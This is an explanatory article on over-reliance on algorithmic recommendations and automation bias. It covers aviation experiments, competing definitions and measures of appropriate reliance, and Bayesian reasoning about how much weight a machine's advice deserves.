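# Over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations in expert decision-making: the concept and its cognitive basis

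## What over-reliance is and where the idea comes from

Over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations is the tendency of decision-makers to follow a computer's advice further than the evidence available to them warrants. Researchers first noticed it in the 1980s among pilots who worked with automated flight systems. Much of the current interest is in doctors, judges, forensic examiners and other experts who assess cases one at a time and see the output of a machine-learning system (software that has learned its task from examples) alongside each case.

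A 1992 flight-simulator experiment is an early example of over-reliance. Airline pilots had to deal with an engine fire, and an automated checklist (a screen that guides the crew through a procedure) wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots still shut down the wrong engine with the automated checklist, compared with 25% with a traditional one.

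The checklist's advice was a *recommendation*, meaning a label, score, proposed action or other output that a system gives on one case to the person who makes the final decision. Acting on a recommendation is *reliance*. The pilots who followed the bad advice over-relied, because the indicators gave them reason to stop. *Under-reliance* is the opposite error, giving a recommendation less influence than the evidence warrants, as a crew would if it dismissed a correct checklist. Since 25% of pilots picked the wrong engine without any computer's help, the automated checklist accounts for closer to 50 percentage points of the error than 75.

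*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, so reliance does not depend on trust alone. People also don't always know what they would do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials on simulated flights in which the experimenters programmed the cockpit's alerting system to announce an engine fire. In a study of such false alerts, every pilot who received one shut the engine down, yet the same pilots said in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

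A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation although contrary information was available, such as shutting down a healthy engine on a computer's advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot flying on autopilot whose aircraft drifts from its planned altitude. No alert sounds and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

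### Operators and their machines, 1983 to 2000

Concern about over-reliance predates the experiment. In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a five-page paper that people still cite heavily. She argued that once engineers have automated most of a job, the operator keeps the tasks that nobody managed to automate and must also watch the machine, which is exhausting. The operator no longer practises the old skills in daily work but must still use them at rare and critical moments. An automated plant therefore needs operators with more training, although people naturally assume it needs less.

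Aviation already used the term *complacency* for too little monitoring of an automated system that the operator assumes to be working. The system itself can contribute to poor monitoring. When one engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the power loss from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep descent.

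Judging whether someone monitored too little requires a standard for how much is enough. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, recount that complacency researchers borrowed one from signal processing, the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. It states that a signal containing no frequency higher than *f* can be completely reconstructed from samples taken at a rate above 2*f*. If the fastest swing in a gauge takes a minute to complete, *f* is one cycle per minute, and the operator has to look slightly more often than once every thirty seconds. An operator who looks less often is complacent by this standard, whether or not anything goes wrong. One who looks often enough but misreads the gauge has made a different kind of mistake. The standard is attractive because luck doesn't affect the judgment, but applying it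 requires knowing how fast the reading can change.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Ibrahim and colleagues equate these two with over-reliance and under-reliance. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who have to work with the result. Researchers have since studied disuse under the name "algorithm aversion", and have documented people who see a system err and then avoid it even where it outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues take this as a reason not to generalise about a standing human tendency to over-rely. That seems right, because the same person may over-rely and under-rely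 with different systems or on different days.

The term *automation bias* came from a research programme by two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago. It covers the errors of omission and commission that people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and processing information themselves. On Mosier and Skitka's account, the cue serves as a mental shortcut.

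Mosier was also the first author of the engine-fire experiment, and its design is a reason for some caution about the famous percentages. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. They also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what is probably the same experiment. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip in a NASA simulator. Crews had to acknowledge each completed item by hand on one electronic checklist, while the other marked items complete automatically.

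The study had only twelve crews. If they were divided evenly among the three checklists, each checklist had four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in four. The even split is a guess, and the percentages may count pilots in some other way, but the result looks more like a striking demonstration that pilots do this than a measurement of how often they do. Mosier and colleagues also drew a broader conclusion than the usual retelling suggests. They warned against making checklist procedures more automatic, whether through an electronic checklist or the old practice of running through the steps from memory, because they thought both discourage crews from gathering information.

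A later experiment with students produced better numbers. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the programme, Skitka describes 80 undergraduates who performed a simplified flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters warned the participants that the aid could fail and told them that the other instruments never would.

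Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while those who watched the gauges without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. A correct gauge or map was on the same screen every time.

Participants with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84 without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed its bad instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance is simply an excess of trust. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task while keeping a joystick steady, so their error rates are weak evidence about experts. Still, Skitka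 established that both kinds of error can be frequent even when people know which source is reliable.

### From the autopilot to advice on single cases

An autopilot runs continuously, and the pilot must notice when it goes wrong. A machine-learning system that scores a mammogram or a defendant's risk of reoffending instead produces one recommendation, and someone must decide whether to act on it. The sampling theorem cannot guide that decision, because a mammogram does not fluctuate. Commission errors become the main concern, although omission errors remain possible when software marks the suspicious spots in an image and leaves the rest blank. Advice may also produce more bias than monitoring aids do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in which automation bias tended to increase when a system recommended a specific action rather than only supporting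 the person's analysis.

The expert also often has information that the system lacks. A physician has talked to the patient, and a judge has watched the witness answer questions, but the system's inputs may include none of this. Mikhaylova and colleagues reflect this in their working definition, which says that over-reliant users decide solely on the system's suggestion and ignore other relevant information, "in particular the clues inaccessible to the system itself". Participants in Skitka's experiment had a guarantee about which source to believe, but an expert with a real case does not. The system may have learned from far more cases than any one person will see, and Mikhaylova and colleagues grant that such systems are more accurate than people on many tasks. A disagreement between the expert and the system therefore does not show which one is wrong, and the expert has to work out how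 much weight to give each.

This is harder when the expert cannot see how the recommendation was produced. A pilot who doubts a fire warning knows roughly what the sensor measures and how it can fail. A radiologist using a machine-learning system to read an X-ray may see only a label and a score, which depend on a great many numerical weights adjusted in training to fit past images. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a further difficulty with large language models, the systems that generate text. The models' fabricated statements are as fluent and confident as their correct ones, and the models do not reliably indicate how uncertain an answer is. The reader therefore lacks cues, such as hesitation, that would show that a human adviser was guessing.

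With an engine, it quickly becomes clear whether the expert or the system was right. In other fields, this can take years. A hiring specialist who predicts whether a candidate will stay in a management job for more than three years, an example Mikhaylova and colleagues take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, has to wait three years to find out. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score will never learn whether that person would have committed another crime if released. Some judgements, such as who should receive a welfare payment, may not have a correct answer to discover. Experts in these fields therefore get little of the feedback that might teach them when to doubt the system. Researchers also can't count how many wrong recommendations people accepted if nobody knows which ones were wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose assessing whether the reasoning that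 led to the decision was sound.

### Why contrary evidence has to be within reach

Suppose a doctor follows a recommendation that later proves wrong, and nothing the doctor knew or could have found out at the time gave reason to doubt it. The patient is harmed, but it is difficult to say what the doctor did wrong. Similarly, someone with no other information who always follows a system that is right 94 times in 100 will make six mistakes in every 100 decisions, and could hardly do better. If those mistakes counted as bias, the only way to avoid bias would be never to take advice from anything fallible.

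Jovchevski and colleagues therefore treat contrary evidence as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be exhibiting automation bias if the flight instruments show a discrepancy, but not if no such discrepancy is available. This requirement also helps experimenters, who can put a contradicting gauge on the screen and see whether participants check it.

The evidence against the recommendation has to be accessible, but the person need not have looked at it. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish two different failures, which they call *weak* and *strong* automation bias. In the weak form, someone follows the recommendation without consulting that evidence, while in the strong form they attend to it and follow the recommendation anyway. Skitka's definition of commission errors explicitly includes both, and a count of those errors alone does not show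 which occurred.

Contrary evidence can also be about the system rather than the case. During the Iraq War of 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators acted on the system's automatic classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. Those errors were a reason to give the classification less weight, even though they did not show what the aircraft were.

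A check is "within reach" only if the expert has time to make it. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israel Defense Forces during the war in Gaza, and cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name before approving it. They argue that, to the extent that analysts had no realistic chance to verify a target, the killings that resulted from errors were wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, rather than automation bias, as other writers have called it. This distinction shifts responsibility from the analyst to whoever set the pace of work, and it means that an organisation cannot solve the problem by telling its staff to be more careful.

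The condition still leaves much to judgement, because some evidence is harder to get than other evidence. Skitka's participants only had to glance at another part of the screen. A radiologist who wants a patient's earlier scans may have to request them from another hospital and wait. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a case somewhere in between, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. The text may have looked fine to them, but a search for any of the six cases would have found nothing, and it is reasonable to expect that check for a document going before a judge.

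## Why researchers have no agreed definition or measure

Few people would dispute that the lawyers with the six invented citations over-relied. But researchers disagree about what makes reliance excessive in general, and the same decisions can count as over-reliance under one definition and under-reliance under another. A made-up example helps compare the definitions. A radiologist reads 100 scans and decides whether each shows a tumour. For every scan, she records a first answer, sees a machine-learning system's recommendation, and then gives a final answer.

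Her first answer is right on 70 scans, and the system is right on 80. They agree on 70 scans, 60 of them correctly. On the other 30, the system is right 20 times and she is right 10 times. She never changes an answer that the system shares. When they disagree, she switches to the system's answer 21 times, and 15 of those switches are correct and 6 are mistakes. She ends up with 79 right answers, nine more than she had alone and one fewer than the system had alone.

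### Trust above the system's reliability

On one view, people over-rely on a system when they trust it more than its reliability warrants. Mikhaylova and colleagues report that trust is now the most common explanation of over-reliance in human-computer interaction. The idea is attractive because it suggests a way to measure over-reliance, by comparing how reliable people think a system is with how well it actually performs, and a way to reduce it, by correcting beliefs that are too high. Experimenters who take this view vary factors that also affect trust between people, such as the user's self-confidence, how well the user can understand the system, and how well it performs.

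People's beliefs about a system predict their behaviour rather poorly. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but still followed its mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Mikhaylova and colleagues also cite experiments in which people became less confident after seeing a system fail, or when its prediction looked less certain, but followed it just as often.

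People can also rely on a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to use it. The radiologist's 100 answers do not show how much she trusts her system. If she thinks it is right 75% of the time, she trusts it too little, but she has still abandoned six correct answers because of it. Excessive trust may well be a cause of over-reliance, but a definition has to identify the behaviour before anyone can study its causes.

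### A reliance rate above the system's accuracy

A second approach also matches reliance to the system's performance, but it looks at behaviour. Under this standard, which Mikhaylova and colleagues describe as widely accepted, if a system is accurate 80% of the time, the expert should rely on it in around 80% of cases. Relying on it more often counts as over-reliance. The right rate is meant to help the expert and the system do better together than either would alone.

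Following an 80%-accurate system 80% of the time works only if the 20% of recommendations that the expert rejects are the wrong ones. Suppose the expert instead follows it on a random 80% of yes-or-no cases and gives the opposite answer on the rest. The followed recommendations are correct in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all cases. The opposite answers are correct only when the system is wrong, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The total is 68%, whereas always following the system gives 80%.

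The result does not depend on choosing 80%. If a system has accuracy *a*, and a person follows it in a random share *a* of cases and reverses its answer in the rest, the person's accuracy is *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is lower than *a* whenever *a* is between 50% and 100%. An expert would not reverse the system's answers at random, but if the radiologist used her own first answer on a random 20% of scans, she would still expect only 78 right answers, because she is less accurate than the system.

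Two people with the same reliance rate can differ widely in accuracy, depending on which recommendations they reject. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Someone who reverses only the 20 wrong ones gets every case right, while someone who reverses 20 of the right ones gets only 60 right, though both followed the system 80% of the time. Mikhaylova and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people must also know when to accept a suggestion.

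The radiologist's final answers match the system's on 91 scans, so by this standard she over-relies. Yet she would have got one more scan right if she had followed the system every time. The 91 scans also include the 70 on which she had already reached the system's answer on her own, and it is odd to call that reliance.

### Accepting wrong advice

Many experimenters avoid the problem with overall rates by looking at right and wrong recommendations separately. They count accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list accepting a wrong output as one of the common definitions of over-reliance, and it is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answers.

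Separating cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong can change how a result looks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice also did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the improvement is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise a score that combines both kinds of cases.

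Another difficulty with counting accepted errors is that the system may not have influenced all of them. The radiologist ends up with the system's wrong answer on 16 scans, but on 10 of them she had made the same mistake before she saw the recommendation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a popular measure that deals with this. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, the participant first answers without help, and the researcher counts only cases in which either the first answer or the recommendation was right, but not both. In a yes-or-no task, these are the cases in which person and system disagree. They have four possible outcomes.

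| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Outcome | Radiologist's scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

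Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is the share of the person's initial mistakes that they corrected when the system was right. RSR is the share of their initial right answers that they kept when the system was wrong. Both would ideally be 1. The radiologist's RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75 and her RSR is 4/10 = 0.40, so she is fairly good at accepting correct advice but bad at rejecting wrong advice.

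One reason to report RAIR and RSR separately is that an average could easily hide opposite changes in them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares example-based explanations with other explanations and with no explanation. People who saw examples had a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people whose explanation only listed important features, and an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than people who received no explanation. These ranges are wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong.

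The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of cases. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe the most common measure as the share of all cases in which a person accepts wrong advice, which is 16% for the radiologist. But she accepted wrong advice on 80% of the scans on which the system was wrong. With Schemmer and colleagues' cases, she gave in to wrong advice 60% of the time. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their main text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix divides the number of correct first answers that people abandoned by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 6/30, or 20%. A reader who saw these four figures in separate papers might think they described very different radiologists.

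Schemmer and colleagues' measure also leaves out 70 of the 100 scans, including the 10 on which both the radiologist and the system were wrong. The system may have done harm in some of those cases, since a doctor who was unsure about a diagnosis might have ordered another test if the system had not confirmed it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. Neither ratio counts cases in which the system's agreement keeps someone from reconsidering.

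### Choosing the system more often than a rational person would

The radiologist's results seem contradictory. She did worse than the system alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more, but she misread more scans by accepting wrong advice (six) than by rejecting right advice (five), which suggests that she should have followed it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that published experiments often have this apparent contradiction. They attribute it to defining appropriate reliance by whether the recommendation was correct.

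Their alternative uses statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's answer when it differs from the person's own:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The radiologist chose the system's answer in 21 of 30 disagreements, so her *γ* is 0.70. To decide whether this is too much, Guo and colleagues compare it with the *γ* of an imaginary rational agent. This agent sees the case, the person's own answer and the recommendation. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, then picks the one with the better expected payoff. People over-rely if their *γ* is higher than the rational agent's and under-rely if it is lower.

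The rational agent's choice depends on whether the scans show signs that the system might be wrong. Suppose first that they show none. The system is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the rational agent always takes its answer, and the rational *γ* is 1. The radiologist's *γ* is 0.70, which is under-reliance.

Now suppose that 12 of the 30 disputed scans show a surgical implant, and that the system is right on only 4 of these while the radiologist is right on 8. On the other 18, the system is right 16 times and she is right twice. The rational agent follows the system on the 18 ordinary scans and the radiologist on the 12 with implants. The rational *γ* is then 18/30 = 0.60, and the radiologist over-relies. Her answers are the same as before, and only the information she could have used has changed.

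Guo and colleagues add two reference points for judging how well a person did. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the human or always following the system, whichever is better. The *rational benchmark* is the score of the rational agent who chooses between them case by case. With one point for each right answer, the radiologist's baseline is 80. The benchmark is 84, from the 60 scans that both got right, 16 of the ordinary disputed scans and 8 of those with implants. The difference of 4 points is the most that anyone could expect to gain from combining her judgement with the system's. The agent cannot score on the 10 scans that both got wrong, because the only options are their two answers.

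The radiologist scored 79, five points below the benchmark. To find out where she lost them, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational agent who has to follow the system exactly as often as she did. This agent would take the system's answer on all 18 ordinary scans and on 3 of those with implants, and would expect a score of 83. The radiologist therefore lost one point because she followed the system too often. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other four points are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the system on the wrong cases. They divide both by the possible gain so that researchers can compare experiments:

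Reliance loss = (benchmark − score of the rational agent with the person's *γ*) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (score of the rational agent with the person's *γ* − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The radiologist's losses are 1/4 and 4/4. Telling her to be more sceptical in general could recover at most the one point. She would gain more from learning that the system has trouble with implants.

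One advantage of using payoffs is that they can penalise some mistakes more than others. A hospital could give a missed tumour a much larger penalty than a false alarm, which would make the rational agent readier to follow a recommendation that reports a tumour. Payoffs also show when a wrong reliance level hardly matters. If both the person and the system are guessing, every level of reliance from 0% to 100% does equally badly.

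#### What changed in three earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three experiments. In the first, published by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in 2019, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Lai and Tan concluded that the more information the system gave participants, the better they did and the more they accepted its answers. According to the reanalysis, anyone who always followed the system would have done better than the participants in every condition, and even a rational agent would have gained very little from also knowing the participants' own answers. The experiment could therefore show little about how people and systems complement each other.

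The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test and a system about as accurate as the participants. People with the system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. Adding explanations did not help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance, because they improved performance when the system was right and worsened it when the system was wrong. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the system more often than a rational agent would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its answers on. Explanations that aim to lower people's trust in general would not have fixed that.

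In the third study, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the recommendation with the case, while others made their own prediction first. The original paper reported no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. The reanalysis found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the recommendations.

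#### The difficulty of knowing what a rational agent would know

These results depend on a good estimate of the rational benchmark, which is hard to get. To calculate what a rational agent would do with a hotel review, a researcher would ideally count how often the system was right about many similar reviews. But no two reviews are quite alike. If the researcher treats each one as unique, the data contain only one true answer for it, and the supposedly rational agent knows that answer. Such an agent would score 90 on the radiologist's scans instead of 84, and the radiologist's discrimination loss would grow from 4 points to 10 although she had done nothing differently.

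Guo and colleagues recognize this and treat the resulting figure as an upper limit. They obtain a lower limit by sorting similar cases into groups and calculating the best choice for each group. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions. The finding about hotel reviews is fairly secure, because even an agent with too much knowledge gained little there. The size of the discrimination loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment is less certain, because the upper limit exaggerates it.

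The method also requires a choice between exactly two answers, so it does not yet cover a judge who has a two-year sentence in mind, sees a recommendation of four, and settles on three. And because *γ* is a rate over a series of decisions, it cannot show whether someone over-relied on the system in any one of them. A radiologist could match the rational agent's *γ* perfectly while following the system on all the scans with implants. Guo and colleagues would record a large discrimination loss but no over-reliance, although most people would probably say that she had over-relied on the system for those scans.

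### Judging by the outcome or by what the person could have known

Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge reliance in hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the term "appropriate reliance" has too many meanings, and they propose two replacements. *Outcome-graded reliance* depends on whether the recommendation someone accepted or rejected turned out to be correct. *Strategy-graded reliance* depends on which could be expected to do better at the time, the person or the system. Guo and colleagues present their framework as a precise version of strategy grading.

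Outcome grading can penalise perfect reasoning. On the 30 disputed scans, the rational agent who knows about implants still accepts two of the system's wrong answers and rejects four of its correct ones, so the agent's RAIR and RSR are both 0.80. Reaching Schemmer and colleagues' ideal of 1 would require information that the scans do not contain. Outcome grading can also reward carelessness, since a doctor who rejects a recommendation because he dislikes computers gets full credit if the recommendation is wrong.

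Outcomes, however, are much easier to agree on. Anyone who has the correct answers can calculate RAIR and RSR, while someone judging a person's strategy has to decide what that person could have known and how much it mattered. Two researchers might disagree about whether a radiologist should have noticed an implant or known that it was relevant. Patients and defendants also have good reason to care about outcomes. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses it could prevent should count them, whether or not the doctors reasoned well.

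Strategy grading seems better for identifying over-reliance as a fault in someone's thinking. It also fits Jovchevski and colleagues' requirement that contrary evidence be accessible. Outcome scores are still useful for comparing groups who see the same cases, provided nobody treats every accepted error as a bias.

The two ways of grading agree most closely when people can check the answer. In Fok and Weld's example, a system highlights a proposed path through a maze, and the user can trace it. Finding a path might have taken a long time, but checking one is quick. Someone who accepts a path that runs through a wall has made a mistake by either standard, because the wall was visible. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes this kind of checking possible.

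Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier studies of AI explanations. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In three others the pair also did better, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The remaining 21 showed no such benefit. The pattern is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were known, and tasks with checkable answers may differ from the rest in other ways.

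The usual explanation for a prediction of reoffending lists the factors that influenced it, such as age and previous arrests. This describes how the system works but does not show the judge whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld place most medical applications in the same category. Experts therefore often work in fields where outcomes are a poor guide to whether they were right to follow the advice.

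### Three views in 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They narrowed 729 search results for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 to 22 experimental studies. They left out studies that only measured accuracy, agreement with the system or how often people changed their minds, because none of these shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

They sort the studies into three views. Ten studies take the *traditional* view, which compares the recommendation with the final answer and counts accepted errors as over-reliance. Another ten take the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take the *dominance* view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023 to describe how strongly a technology influences its users and whether this helps or harms their decisions. The names for the eight possible combinations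 of answers show how much the views differ.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
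| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

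In the dominance view, "over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the system's, which can be beneficial. The radiologist's 15 corrections made with the system's help count as beneficial over-reliance, while in the other two views they are what she should have done. The dominance view has the advantage of including cases in which person and system agree from the start. But it cannot show whether the system contributed to a mistake that both made, so the 10 scans that she and the system both got wrong count as "detrimental reliance" even if the recommendation had no effect on her.

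The studies also differ in other ways that make them hard to compare. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, so readers could conclude that people mostly rely too much on recommendations simply because researchers look for that error more often. Participants answer before they see the recommendation in twenty studies and see it from the start in four, some of which use both procedures. RAIR and RSR can be calculated only when participants give a first answer. But many experts see the recommendation from the start, and having to commit to an answer first may change how they treat it.

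The most serious limitation for understanding experts is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers paid to do short online tasks. Only two used people with relevant knowledge of the field or of AI. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and estimating the nutritional content of food. About a third of the studies used a simulated system instead of a real one. The samples were reasonably large, averaging around 309 participants, but researchers cannot learn from crowd workers how a radiologist behaves after twenty years of reading scans. An expert has more knowledge to help catch mistakes, and may also have more confidence, less time and a legal duty to decide.

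Raees and Papangelis want researchers to settle on standard measures. That would help, but no single measure could answer every question. Finding out how many errors a system causes requires a different measure from finding out whether doctors reason badly. At the least, a paper should state which cases it counts, what denominator it uses, and whether participants answered before seeing the recommendation.

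### When there is no answer to check

Measures based on accuracy require a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there is often none when people ask a language model for career advice or help with writing. The model may also give arguments for both sides, or support a recommendation with one good reason and one bad one. If a user accepts the argument but rejects the recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that AI advice can influence people's moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent, so people can be influenced even when there is no correct answer.

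Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance by its results: someone relies on a language model and does not achieve the desired outcome, which might be a satisfactory essay or the user's wellbeing some weeks later. Researchers can then study cases without an answer key, but they are again judging reliance in hindsight. A person might take sensible advice to accept a job and lose it when the company goes bankrupt, which would count as over-reliance. Users may also want something that is bad for them, and relying on a model that helps them get it would not count.

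Mikhaylova and colleagues' alternative is to assess the reasoning by the standards of logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. How much researchers can determine by those standards depends on the kind of judgement. A jailed defendant either would or would not have reoffended if released, although researchers cannot observe which. They can still ask what probability the evidence supported and whether the judge changed her estimate by a reasonable amount after seeing the risk score. Mikhaylova and colleagues take this approach when they propose treating over-reliance as neglect of the base rate.

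When a caseworker has to decide which of two families needs a flat more urgently, there may be no fact that a probability could describe. Researchers can still check whether she read both files, whether her reasons support her decision, and whether she would treat a similar family the same way. They could also give two groups of caseworkers the same files with opposite recommendations. Some difference between the groups would be reasonable, since a recommendation may carry information about how officials decided earlier cases. But if nearly everyone approved whichever family the system named, and did not mention the facts in favour of the other, it would be hard to believe they had weighed the files at all.

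Assessing reasoning takes more work than counting errors, and people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also recording what people do, such as whether they click on a source or ask a follow-up question. They suggest that someone who relies heavily on a model and rarely verifies anything may be over-relying even if the usual measures show no problem. Such records can show that a caseworker never opened a file, but not whether she gave any weight to a file she did open.

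## When following the algorithm is rational: Bayesian models of deference

We can call a doctor's reliance on a recommendation excessive only if we know how much weight the recommendation deserved. When the question has a true answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour, we can use probability theory to calculate that weight. Doctors already do this for laboratory tests, and the method applies equally well to the output of a machine-learning system.

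### A recommendation as a test result

Suppose a system labels each scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Its *recall*, the share of patients with a tumour whom it flags, is 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of patients without a tumour whom it flags, is 10%. The doctor also needs a *prior probability*, which is how likely a tumour was before she saw the recommendation. The usual starting point is the *base rate*, the share of similar patients who have a tumour, which here is 5%.

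Out of 1,000 such patients, 50 have a tumour, and the system flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients who have none. Of the 140 flagged patients, 45, or about 32%, have a tumour. This 32% is the *posterior probability*, how likely a tumour is once the doctor has taken the recommendation into account.

Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any numbers. The probability of a hypothesis *H*, given a positive recommendation *R*, is the share of all cases in which both hold, divided by the share in which *R* holds:

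P(*H* | *R*) = P(*H* and *R*) ÷ P(*R*)

The share in which both hold is the recall times the prior. A positive recommendation can also occur without a tumour, so the denominator has to include the false alarms:

P(*H* | *R*) = recall × P(*H*) ÷ [recall × P(*H*) + false-positive rate × P(not *H*)]

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose this version of the rule as the standard for someone who receives a machine-learning recommendation. With the numbers above, it gives 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), which is again about 0.32.

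When 5% of patients are ill, a flag from a system that is right about 90% of both ill and healthy patients raises the probability of illness to only about 32%. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones nineteen to one, so the system wrongly flags more healthy patients than it correctly flags ill ones. A doctor can therefore reasonably doubt a flag at this prior. The prior would have to be 10% for a flag to raise the probability to 50%, because out of 1,000 patients the system would then flag 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy.

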